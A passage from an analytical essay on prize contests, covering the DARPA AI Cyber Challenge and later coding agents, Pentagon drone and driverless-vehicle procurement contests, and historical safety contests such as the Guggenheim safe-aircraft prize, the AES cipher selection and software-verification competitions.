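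The teams' engineering seems to have helped most in avoiding wrong repairs. Of the Claude Code repairs that passed every automatic test, 38 per cent were wrong, compared with between 16 and 21 per cent for the two highest-scoring teams. Some of Claude Code's wrong repairs suppressed the crash without removing its cause. One stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges. The more accurate systems tested each repair against several proofs, ran more fuzzing afterwards or had a language model review the result.

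Several of the study's authors had a stake in the contest, including members of the winning team and two other finalists, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the event. ARPA-H, which co-sponsored the contest, funded the research, along with a gift from Team Atlanta. The finding that ordinary tools could handle about half the flaws is more credible given these ties, because it makes the contest look less impressive. The study's emphasis on reliability warrants a little more caution because reliability was the winner's great strength, although the scores over time support that emphasis.

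The fuzzing baseline also relied on a component of the winning system, so it may have been somewhat better than the tools a developer could have used without the contest. Longer runs or better starting inputs might have found more flaws. Zhang and colleagues present their figures as approximating what the finalists should have been able to solve, not as a limit on what fuzzing can do.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

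Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits, mainly because it kept its system running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The likely trigger was a task based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which filled about a terabyte of disk space when the systems prepared it for testing. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and the system did almost nothing for the rest of the final.

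Other teams lost points to smaller errors. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, but it lost most of its repair points because of a fault in how its system submitted repairs, and it came sixth. Even the winner failed on every task from one Java project without noticing. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, said on DARPA's podcast that the team had found a serious fault six hours before the deadline and repaired it at five in the morning. If the team had missed it, the ranking might have been very different.

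Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied the ordinary tools reliably would have finished in the top three and earned at least $1.5 million. In this, the contest resembled the desert races, where teams mostly combined known methods into a machine that kept going for hours. A sponsor who wants something that hospitals can use should reward such reliability, but it is then hard to tell from the scores which methods work best. The organisers' logs don't help much either, because they were kept for scoring and recorded what the systems did, not why they failed. The study recommends that organisers enter their own baseline system next time.

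Many of the contestants already worked in the field. Shellphish had come third in 2016, and Theori's Tyler Nighswander had been on the winning team that year. One of the smallest teams, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, came fourth with a system whose code was more than 90 per cent AI-generated. If AI tools keep reducing the work of building an entry, outsiders may find later software contests easier to join. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible, said that the entrants had at first doubted that AI would help and changed their minds during the contest. The contest may therefore have influenced experts' choices, though they might have changed their minds anyway as language models improved.

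### Putting the systems to use

To collect their prize money, the finalists had to release their systems for anyone to use. All seven did so within weeks of the final, but few outsiders could run them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the released code and found that every team had designed its system for the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Outsiders also could not easily combine one team's search method with another's repair method, because each system's parts depended on one another.

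Chin and colleagues belong to the winning team and built a replacement platform, so they had a reason to stress these problems. Their own table shows that three of the seven teams later released versions that run on a single machine and a fourth published instructions for doing so. Trail of Bits had a laptop version ready soon after the final. Making the winning system portable still took further work. After moving it to their platform, Chin and colleagues used it to find ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. In April 2026 the platform became an early-stage project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group (Georgia Tech, 2026).

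DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on important software. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The sponsors paid out $830,000, or $10,000 a flaw, and kept the rest. Unlike in the final, the teams had to deal with developers who could ignore or reject their reports.

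Companies that run power plants, hospitals and other critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies did not understand how the systems would fit into their operations, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has fixed many flaws in medical devices with the US health department, but it had to build an entirely new system to do so. The contest provided source code, while a device usually contains only the compiled program, which is harder for language models to read.

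Researchers also use the software flaws from the contest as a test set. *Prism* (2026) describes a repair system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest. A shared test makes later methods easier to compare, even if no one uses the original systems.

### What general-purpose agents did a few months later

In February 2026 members of the winning team gave the same 63 flaws to ordinary coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports on ten combinations of agent and language model, all with default settings. The best repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36. Claude Code had repaired 33 with the older model, despite having three runs to the newer agents' one.

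A single off-the-shelf agent could therefore repair about as many flaws as all seven contest systems had together six months earlier. The agents again had the advantage of starting with a proof of each flaw, and they did not have to run unattended for 143 hours. They probably had not seen the answers, since DARPA had not yet finished releasing the contest's data. About 20 per cent of the best agent's repairs that passed the automatic tests were still wrong, close to the rate for the leading contest systems.

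Progress in finding flaws was also fast. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws and that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that this was "the world that we've been living in for a while now". Other former contestants, some of whom sell competing services, argued that their own systems were much cheaper and that a company might spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and learn little. Chin and colleagues note that a contest system can itself cost more than $1,000 an hour if nobody limits its spending.

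These results help estimate $T_0$, the unknown date when the ability would have arrived without the contest. For repairing a known flaw, $T_0$ seems to be early 2026 at the latest, so the contest brought this ability forward by perhaps half a year. That estimate could be too low if the contest influenced the AI companies, which supplied models and advice to the teams. The contest may have saved more time in developing systems that work by themselves for days to find, prove and repair flaws, because these need engineering that a better model doesn't automatically provide. Even so, a gain of several years is hard to believe given how quickly the models improved.

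### Help for defenders and for attackers

A system that finds flaws can serve an attacker as well as a defender. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the contest systems for attacks, or misuse the contest's data on real flaws before developers have repaired them. Whether the contest made software safer depends on which side gained more time. For any one flaw,

$$\text{change in exposure} = A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{repair}}$$

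where exposure is the time during which attackers know of the flaw and a user has not yet installed a repair. $A_{\text{attack}}$ is how much earlier attackers find the flaw because of the contest, and $A_{\text{repair}}$ is how much earlier the user installs the repair.

Suppose that the released systems help attackers find a flaw six months sooner and help developers repair it eleven months sooner. Phones that install the repair automatically are then exposed for five fewer months. For an old hospital scanner that nobody updates, $A_{\text{repair}}$ is zero and exposure grows by six months. The contest may therefore have made well-maintained software safer and neglected equipment less safe. Carney points out that makers of such equipment often build on open-source software, so a repair there can reach them without an agreement with a contest team. The repair still helps only once somebody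 installs it.

The organisers designed the contest to favour defence. A repair earned three times as many points as proof of a flaw, and attacking an opponent earned none. Kudu Dynamics and its partners reported real flaws privately and kept the details secret until the developers released a repair or a deadline passed, usually after 90 days. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest might let systems attack each other's repairs. This would test the repairs more strictly, but it would also reward teams for getting better at attacking.

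If general-purpose models would soon have offered much the same ability, releasing the systems added little danger, but also less protection than the sponsors claim. The release probably helped defenders more than attackers, because attackers with money and skill could already use fuzzing and commercial models, while volunteers who maintain free software often have neither the money nor the time. That judgement would be wrong if the systems helped many unskilled attackers find serious flaws they could not otherwise have found.

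Finding flaws faster than people can repair them also burdens developers. The contest systems left 13 of the 25 real flaws for human developers to repair. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bounty scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. A sponsor could reduce this burden by paying only after a project's developers have accepted a repair. Teams would wait longer for their money but would have a strong reason to check their work before sending it.

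## Military prizes that lead directly to purchases

The winners of DARPA's races had to find their own customers, but the US Defense Department now also runs contests to choose what it will buy. In June 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, set up a $20 million prize pool for "ready-now" uncrewed systems (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon prize challenge seeks 'ready-now' uncrewed systems*). Larger contests followed for attack drones, driverless cars and software that commands groups of drones.

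These contests move much faster than the races did. Companies had 12 days to apply for the drone software contest and 17 days for the car contest. Hardly anybody can start a project in that time, so the contests mainly attract companies that already have something to show. A contest like this could still create a new ability, or it could just select a supplier or lower a price.

| Contest | Launched | Reward | Purchases by early December 2026 |
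|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | December 2025 | Orders from a $1.1 billion budget | About 30,000 drones after round one, with about 60,000 planned after round two |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | January 2026 | Up to $100 million, then contracts | Results not yet published |
| Swarm Forge | First test January 2026 | Contracts | 25 companies chosen for contracts |
| ROADS (driverless cars on bases) | May 2026 | Up to $30 million, then orders | Trials under way |

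### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

An older DARPA contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, moved more slowly toward purchases. In August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final, and its program then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force pilot. The simulator made this easier by giving the program its opponent's exact position. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training flights.

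DARPA held the trials to attract developers to a research programme it had already started. Under that programme, AI software first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. By then the developers had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, but DARPA said they never had to take over during the dogfights. It did not say which aircraft won. Some of the software came from Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021.

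The trials helped create software that could dogfight, at least in simulation, but a real dogfight took three more years of contract research. The trials did not lead directly to a purchase. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone wingmen, which are uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The 2020 result may have made the Air Force more willing to trust such software, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the research that followed.

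### Attack drones bought by leaderboard

The Drone Dominance Program provides the best evidence on contests as a way of buying, because it has already led to large orders. It consists of four rounds, called Gauntlets, for small drones that fly into a target and explode. The first took place in Georgia in February and March 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes how 26 companies gave their drones to military operators, who had two hours of training before they attacked fixed targets up to 6.6 miles away. The score combined results in open country, results in a built-up area, the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones the company could make, which a buyer needs to know but DARPA's robot contests did not need to assess.

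Eleven companies qualified for orders. Skycutter, a British company, came first with 99.3 points out of 100 and could sell up to 2,500 drones. The tenth-placed company scored 70.1 and could sell up to 1,600, so most of the reward came from qualifying. In the second round, order sizes rose more steeply with rank. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the department ordered 14,000 drones from the American company Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy. Together, these orders make up more than a third of the planned total. A steeper scale gives companies more reason to improve, but it makes the buyer more dependent on a few of them.

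The contest selected suppliers quickly, with the first leaderboard appearing about three months after the programme's launch. Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort to buy thousands of drones, missed an important delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. But Replicator was meant to buy highly autonomous machines, which are harder to make than the simple drones in the first Gauntlet.

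Announcing orders is also easier than filling them. A department release republished in UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* puts the first round's orders at 30,000 drones. But the published maximums for eight of the 11 winners add up to 16,660, and if the other three orders also followed the ranking, the total could not exceed 22,500. By the summer of 2026, the military had accepted a first batch of unstated size, and manufacturers had shipped nearly 2,000 more drones.

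The programme created few new capabilities. Skycutter's entry was a version of a drone that its Ukrainian partner, SkyFall, was already making at a rate of one every 23 seconds, Skycutter's co-founder Vincent Gardner told Axios (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). Neros had sent its first prototypes to Ukraine in 2023 and already had orders from the US Army and Marine Corps. The war in Ukraine probably did far more than the contest to develop these drones. American forces first fired American-made one-way attack drones in combat about a week before the contest's first results came out, according to DroneXL (2026), so the new orders cannot explain that use.

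The programme may have created a supply of cheap drones without Chinese parts. Its rules forbid such parts, and SkyFall and Skycutter redesigned their drone to comply. Gardner also told the BBC that the business might have to move to the United States, because the Pentagon had shown more interest than the British defence ministry. In that case the contest would have moved production from one country to another, which may be what the sponsor wants.

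Officials say the drones improved a great deal between the rounds. According to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026), all 11 drone models tested at long range in the second round reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent of drones in the first had managed 10. The first figure may count models that succeeded at least once, and the second may count individual flights. If 24 per cent of flights succeed, a model that makes ten flights has a 94 per cent chance of reaching the distance at least once. The department had also reduced the field from 49 companies at the qualifying event to 19 in the second round. The drones very likely did get better, but flying the best models from the first round again would have shown by how much.

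### Did the contest lower the price?

The department wants the price of a drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 as it increases its orders from 30,000 to 150,000 a round. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the first contracts were worth up to $150 million in total, at no more than $5,000 per drone.

The Marine Corps was already paying less. Under a separate contract, it bought about 8,000 drones from Neros for $17 million, or roughly $2,125 each. SkyFall's similar drones cost between $300 and $1,500. Prices may differ because of cameras, controllers or the ban on Chinese parts, but the programme's $3,000 target doesn't look ambitious next to these figures.

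Larger orders would probably lower the price even without a contest. A common rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that the cost per unit falls by about 20 per cent each time total output doubles. If output grows fivefold, a $5,000 drone should then cost

$$5{,}000 \times 0.8^{\log_2 5} \approx \$2{,}980$$

This is almost exactly the department's target. An ordinary contract for 150,000 drones might therefore reach the same price, perhaps sooner, because one manufacturer would gain experience faster than eleven sharing the orders. But competition could stop that manufacturer from keeping the savings as profit.

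Ascent AeroSystems, which came tenth in the first round, usually sells its Spirit drone for between $9,995 and $14,000. If it entered that model, as Inside Unmanned Systems believes, it would have to cut the price by at least half to fill its order. Officials say the drones in the second round are cheaper than those in the first, but they have not given each company's price. The leaderboard would be more useful to taxpayers if it included these prices.

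### Driverless cars for army bases

The ROADS prize (Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment) goes furthest in buying an ability that already exists. The department owns more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks, and many stand idle for 22 or 23 hours a day. DIU (2026) asked for "consumer-proven" technology when it launched the contest with the Army in May 2026, and pointed out that people in several American cities could already order a driverless car. It also noted that DARPA's races had helped start that industry nearly two decades earlier.

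DIU's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)* offers payments in stages as companies progress. Up to ten companies could receive as much as $500,000 each for a demonstration. Those chosen for a trial on a base are eligible for up to $10 million, and the department may then place orders. Entrants must be able to deliver up to 1,000 vehicles within a year of the contest's end.

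But an entrant could apply with a car that steered and controlled its speed while a driver watched, as long as it had a credible plan to do without the driver on public roads within 12 to 24 months. ROADS may therefore help some companies finish their technology. It also gives them a place to test, because they may be able to run driverless cars on a military base before regulators allow them on public roads.

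*The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that five entrants reached the trials at Fort Benning and Fort Hood. One is a partnership between Forterra, a military supplier, and May Mobility, whose co-founder Edwin Olson was on MIT's team in the 2007 race. Forterra already runs robotaxis for soldiers at an Army medical centre in North Carolina. Like the drone contest, ROADS is mainly a way for the military to choose among suppliers, some of which it already knows.

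The Army will find it harder to tell whether the cars save money. DIU blames the idle vehicles partly on poor access and outdated methods of assigning them. A booking app for cars with human drivers might solve much of that problem. The Army could test this by giving one base the app alone and another the app with driverless cars. Otherwise it may credit the driving software with savings that came from sharing cars.

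The trials are also too small to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, which would take millions of miles of driving. Six cars that each drove 100 miles a day for 100 days would cover only 60,000 miles, and an ordinary driver would have an 89 per cent chance of covering that distance without a police-recorded crash. Waymo's much longer record is more informative, but Waymo is not one of the five entrants, and its record does not apply to their software.

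### Swarms and the software to command them

The Orchestrator contest is the most likely of the four to create a new ability. Most military drones need at least one trained operator each. In January 2026, DIU, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group offered up to $100 million for software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet in plain language (DIU, 2026). For example, an officer might tell a group of boats to hold their position and save power unless a threat crosses a certain line. The software would have to turn this order into instructions for each boat, and keep working if jamming cut its link to the officer.

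The contest consists of sprints, which are short stages of increasing difficulty. Companies had to be ready to start within ten days of selection, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, and the organisers planned to finish in six months. Failing a sprint eliminates a company, which should identify weak systems better than a single final does. A system with an even chance of passing each stage has only a 3 per cent chance of passing five in a row. But nobody can join after the first sprint, so a company with a better system in April could not have entered.

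Much of what is known about the entrants comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reported that the two are working on the whole project, and that the later of its five phases include finding and attacking targets. OpenAI joined two defence companies in a narrower role, only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and its technology would not fly the drones or choose targets (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026).

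Google submitted one of the successful proposals but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Anthropic also applied, during a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, 2026). The contest therefore selects companies partly by what they are willing to build, and the company with the best software for the task may be unwilling to supply it.

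No results have been published yet. On 19 November 2026, months after the contest was due to end, the department said it would release them on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Even a successful result would need to be compared with earlier work. Years before, the Navy had tested groups of about a dozen autonomous boats, though only in simple manoeuvres. Five days before the contest opened, a lead drone and three followers struck three mock tanks in seconds in the first Swarm Forge test. One person had picked the targets, and software from the company Auterion then coordinated the drones. A successful result would add the ability to command many kinds of vehicle from different makers without special training.

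Swarm Forge is a related series of trials run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Its organisers want at least four drones to complete a mission together, using products from more than one company, and aim to have tested systems ready for military units within 90 days. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the organisers received 133 proposals for the June 2026 trial and chose 25 companies. All 25 were to get contracts, including those that came only to watch, which makes Swarm Forge closer to a research contract with a public test than to a prize. No results from the June trial appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any system met the 90-day goal.

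### Human control and the pace of testing

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve every attack. It also requires realistic testing before the military uses such weapons.

The contest rules leave similar room for interpretation. The Swarm Forge solicitation calls for "minimal operator intervention" but also for "meaningful human command", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*. Both are possible if one person sets the task and the drones work out the details, but they conflict when the number of decisions grows. If one operator supervises 30 drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, the operator has at most ten seconds for each decision.

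The Orchestrator guidance is more specific. The software must show operators when it has lost contact and what the vehicles may do by themselves, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This rule is useful, and judges could test it by cutting the link without warning and asking the operator what the vehicles are doing. But an operator who knows that control is lost may still be unable to stop the drone.

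The Decoder reports that several Pentagon officials told Bloomberg they were worried about putting generative AI into weapons and wanted to limit it to translating commands. Others object to the reduction in independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless.

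Officials reply that delay is dangerous too. DIU's director, Owen West, said adversaries were expanding their drone forces "at an alarming rate". Emil Michael, who was DIU's acting director when the Orchestrator contest began, said companies would have to prove their products in realistic conditions alongside military operators, and the department would drop any that could not deliver. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

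Michael's argument is reasonable, since a drone that soldiers have flown in a contest is a safer purchase than one they have seen only in a brochure. But the contests are better at measuring performance than at finding rare faults. The second Gauntlet included 1,858 flights by 23 models, or about 81 per model. If a model had no dangerous failures in 81 flights, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an order of 14,000 drones would have about 500 dangerous failures if each drone flew once.

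Michael was also the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who must approve large prizes under the defence prize statute. ROADS cites that statute. If the Orchestrator contest relies on it too, the person responsible for checking the plan also ran the office that proposed it.

Speed is easiest to justify for cheap drones whose operators choose the target. If one model proves unreliable, the military can stop buying it, and the other manufacturers' drones will still work. Software that commands a whole fleet needs more caution, because a single fault could affect every vehicle at once. The Army's plan for ROADS is a reasonable model for such software. People first drive the cars to map the routes, then safety drivers supervise the software, and the cars may run empty only after both steps. The routes also avoid airfields and ammunition stores.

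## Past contests for safety, security and verification

Most of the contests so far rewarded speed, strength or range. Organisers can include safety in a contest in three ways. They can make it an entry condition and turn away any machine that fails a check, as DARPA did at its Lift Challenge. They can score it alongside other qualities, as with good driving in the Urban Challenge. Or they can make it the goal, so that the safest entry wins.

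Teams have no reason to exceed an entry condition, and they have to divide their time among the qualities that are scored. If safety is the goal, the whole prize depends on it, but a team could then win with an aircraft that never flies, so the organisers have to make usefulness the entry condition.

Four precedents made safety, security or protection from harm the goal. Their winners had very different fates.

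### An aircraft that was hard to stall

In April 1927 the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics, an American foundation, announced a Safe Aircraft Competition with a first prize of $100,000 and five prizes of $10,000 each. The fund wanted better aerodynamics "without sacrificing the good practical qualities of present day aircraft" (quoted in Aviation Week, 1930).

The main danger was the stall. Below a certain speed an aircraft's wings can no longer hold it up, and it may drop into a spin. That speed is

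$$v_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S C}}$$

where $W$ is the aircraft's weight, $\rho$ is the density of the air, $S$ is the wing area and $C$ is the greatest lift coefficient the wing can reach, which depends on its shape. The rules turned safety into measured flight tests. In one of them, the aircraft had to be able to glide as slowly as 38 miles an hour. Suppose an ordinary aircraft of the same weight could glide no slower than 50. Its designers would have to increase $S \times C$ by about 73 per cent.

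According to Visschedijk (2025), in *Curtiss 54 Tanager*, the American manufacturer Curtiss decided it could not adapt any of the existing aircraft to the rules. It designed a new aircraft, the Tanager, with long wings, flaps along their whole rear edge and automatic slots, which keep air flowing smoothly over a wing at low speed.

Twenty-seven designers and manufacturers signed up, but Time's *AERONAUTICS* reported that only 15 aircraft appeared for the trials and that six of those withdrew without attempting them. In the end, only the Curtiss Tanager and a biplane from the British company Handley Page were left. The British aircraft passed most of the qualifying tests but could not glide slowly enough, according to a January 1930 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The judges, under Orville Wright, gave Curtiss first prize. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission later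 wrote that the Tanager won by one point. The newspaper report is more convincing because it dates from the time and identifies the test the British aircraft failed.

The contest produced a new ability, if Curtiss was right that no existing aircraft could have passed. But the Tanager remained the only one of its kind, partly because large wings, flaps and slots add weight and cost, and large wings reduce cruising speed. Manufacturers had expected this. The 1930 article *SAFE AVIATION*, in Papers Past, explains that they cared far more about production and sales than about "freak machines". Copying the design also risked a lawsuit. Time reported that Handley Page claimed a patent on the slots and sued for three times whatever the Tanager won. The award also came about two months after the Wall Street crash.

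The main reason was probably that nobody had to buy a safer aircraft. The Fund offered no orders, and no regulator adopted its tests. For decades afterwards, American rules allowed single-engine light aircraft to stall at up to 70 miles an hour. The Fund had not expected immediate general use, so it may not have been disappointed.

The Centennial of Flight Commission credits the contest with starting the development of modern short take-off aircraft, which use many such devices. This overstates the contest's role, since Handley Page already had its patent and the last two aircraft both used slots. The contest more likely gave later designers a worked example and a set of tests to design for.

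### A faster oil skimmer

In 2010 BP's Macondo well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. XPRIZE responded with the $1.4 million Wendy Schmidt Oil Cleanup X Challenge, named after its donor. It was a safety prize in the broad sense that it was meant to limit the harm from an accident. Entrants had to build a skimmer, a machine that lifts oil off water. According to The Maritime Executive, a skimmer had to recover more than 2,500 gallons of oil a minute, and oil had to make up more than 70 per cent of the liquid it collected.

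Of 350 teams that applied, ten took their machines to Ohmsett, a US government test tank in New Jersey. Five came from the United States and the others from Norway, Finland and the Netherlands, National Geographic (2011) reported. Two teams won prizes. *Team Elastec's grooved disk oil skimmer* (Lavelle, 2011) reported that Elastec, an Illinois company, won the $1 million first prize with grooved discs that recovered 4,670 gallons a minute at 89.5 per cent efficiency. The industry standard was about 1,100 gallons a minute, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara.

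Elastec was already an established maker of spill equipment, and UCSB traces the winning design to earlier research at the university. In XPRIZE's *How One Breakthrough Changed Oil Cleanup Forever*, the company says the drawings had "sat in a dusty box, waiting for the market to accept it". If so, the contest speeded up the development of a product rather than the invention behind it. Elastec has some reason to flatter the contest's sponsor, but little reason to say that its idea was old, which makes that part of its account more credible.

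It is less clear whether customers adopted the skimmer. XPRIZE's *Wendy Schmidt Oil Cleanup XCHALLENGE* describes the technology as "now deployed worldwide". This is plausible, because American law has required tanker owners and oil companies since 1990 to arrange for cleanup equipment before any spill, which gave Elastec a kind of customer that Curtiss lacked. But the claim comes from the sponsor, and sales figures or measurements from a real spill would be better evidence. The same page says the skimmer recovered over 90 per cent of spilled oil, but the test measured how much of the collected liquid was oil. A skimmer could score 90 per cent on that test and still leave most of a spill in the sea.

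A tank also makes the job easier by keeping the oil in one place, whereas at sea it spreads out. Suppose two boats tow a floating barrier with a 100-metre opening at half a metre a second, through oil a tenth of a millimetre thick. They will gather about 80 gallons a minute, so a skimmer that can handle 4,670 will be idle almost all the time. The oil would have to be about 6 millimetres thick to use the skimmer's full capacity. A faster skimmer helps near a leak, or where barriers have already trapped a thick layer, but elsewhere the bottleneck is finding and gathering the oil, which the contest did not reward.

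### A cipher that rivals tried to break

By the 1990s the US government needed a new cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. The old one, DES, had keys so short that in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, had asked for replacements in September 1997. It offered no cash, but the winner would become the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The winner's designers had to let anyone in the world use it royalty-free.

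Nobody can test a cipher the way they would test a skimmer. The new cipher had to support keys of at least 128 bits, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The real danger is that somebody finds a shortcut. Ordinary trials won't reveal one, so the only useful test is to have clever people look for a shortcut and see whether they fail to find it.

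NIST attracted skilled attackers to its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) contest by publishing every entry. In August 1998 it announced 15 candidates, from submitters in twelve countries, and invited attacks on all of them. Many of the people best able to break a cipher had entered one of their own, so they had a strong reason to find faults in the others. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) write in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that NIST chose five finalists in August 1999 and received 37 conference papers and 136 sets of public comments for the second round.

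The attacks showed how large a safety margin a cipher had, as well as whether it could be broken. A cipher of this kind repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, several times. Rijndael, the entry of the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, uses 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on key length. Attackers start with a version that has fewer rounds and try to break as many rounds as they can. In 2000 a group that included most of the designers of Twofish, a rival finalist, published an attack on seven rounds of Rijndael. The ten-round version therefore had three rounds to spare against the best attack its competitors could find.

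NIST rejected a points system because people disagreed about how to weigh the criteria and any scores would have been open to dispute. Its staff put security first, then considered cost and flexibility together, and in October 2000 they proposed Rijndael. Khan's warning about arbitrary prize committees could apply to a decision like this, but NIST had published the evidence, so any cryptographer could check the reasoning, and the losing entrants had the expertise to challenge it.

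Choosing a single winner carries a particular risk in security, because one successful attack would affect everyone. Some commenters wanted a second cipher in reserve. NIST decided against it, partly because every extra cipher would add to the cost of products. It noted that an older approved cipher, Triple DES, would remain available, and that it could reconsider the four other finalists if somebody broke Rijndael. Experts had already spent years examining those four designs, so they were more useful to the sponsor than losing entries are in most contests.

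NIST published the standard in November 2001 and then began testing whether products implemented it correctly. Companies that wanted to sell encryption to federal agencies had good reason to adopt it, and the cipher soon spread to web browsers, phones and disk drives. Nobody published a practical attack on the full cipher over the next two decades, and the contest is the clearest success of the four precedents.

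The AES contest probably speeded up agreement on a cipher more than the invention of one. Daemen and Rijmen had already published Square, a forerunner of the winning cipher, Rijndael, in 1997. The National Security Agency had secretly helped with the earlier standard, DES, and people suspected a hidden weakness for years afterwards. If NIST had picked the new standard in secret, it might have appeared sooner than 2001, but foreign companies would have had less reason to trust it.

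### Contests between programs that prove things

Rival experts can miss a fault. A verifier is a program that instead tries to prove that another program or a neural network has some property for every possible input. Two yearly contests compare verifiers. SV-COMP, which began in 2012, covers ordinary software, and VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, covers neural networks.

Money plays little part in SV-COMP or VNN-COMP. Huawei offered €5,000 in one category of SV-COMP in 2026, and VNN-COMP invites sponsors to support cash prizes. Developers can publish a short paper about their tool and see how it compares with others. Both contests penalize wrong answers heavily.

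| Answer | SV-COMP points | VNN-COMP points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 2 | 10 |
| Correct report of a fault | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong proof | −32 | −150 |
| False alarm | −16 | −150 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

A tool that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p - 32(1-p)$ points on average for claiming a proof in SV-COMP. This is positive only if $p$ is above 94 per cent, and the threshold for VNN-COMP is almost the same. The AI Cyber Challenge was far more lenient. But even 94 per cent is much lower than an engineer certifying a flight computer would want.

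For many kinds of task, SV-COMP therefore requires tools to supply evidence as well as an answer. This evidence, called a "witness", may be the steps that lead to a fault or the key facts behind a proof. Other programs, many of them from rival teams, then check it. If none of them confirms a required witness, the answer earns no points. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that checkers have five minutes of computing time for a proof, while the verifier has fifteen. This rewards tools whose proofs are easy to check. For many proofs of memory safety, the contest still only checks the tool's answer against the one its organisers expect.

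The 2026 contest had 36,402 tasks in the programming language C. CPAchecker, from LMU Munich, won the category for proving that a program never reaches a forbidden state. It earned 46 per cent of the possible points across all C tasks, but only 21 per cent on a set of tasks from real software, including Linux drivers and code from Intel and Amazon. Another tool, ESBMC-kind, earned 40 per cent of the points overall but only 14 out of 7,140 on that set.

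Unlike DARPA's robot contests, SV-COMP also tests older tools on each year's new tasks. The organisers run about thirty older verifiers that their developers no longer maintain, so readers can compare old and new tools on the same problems.

### How large a network can a verifier check?

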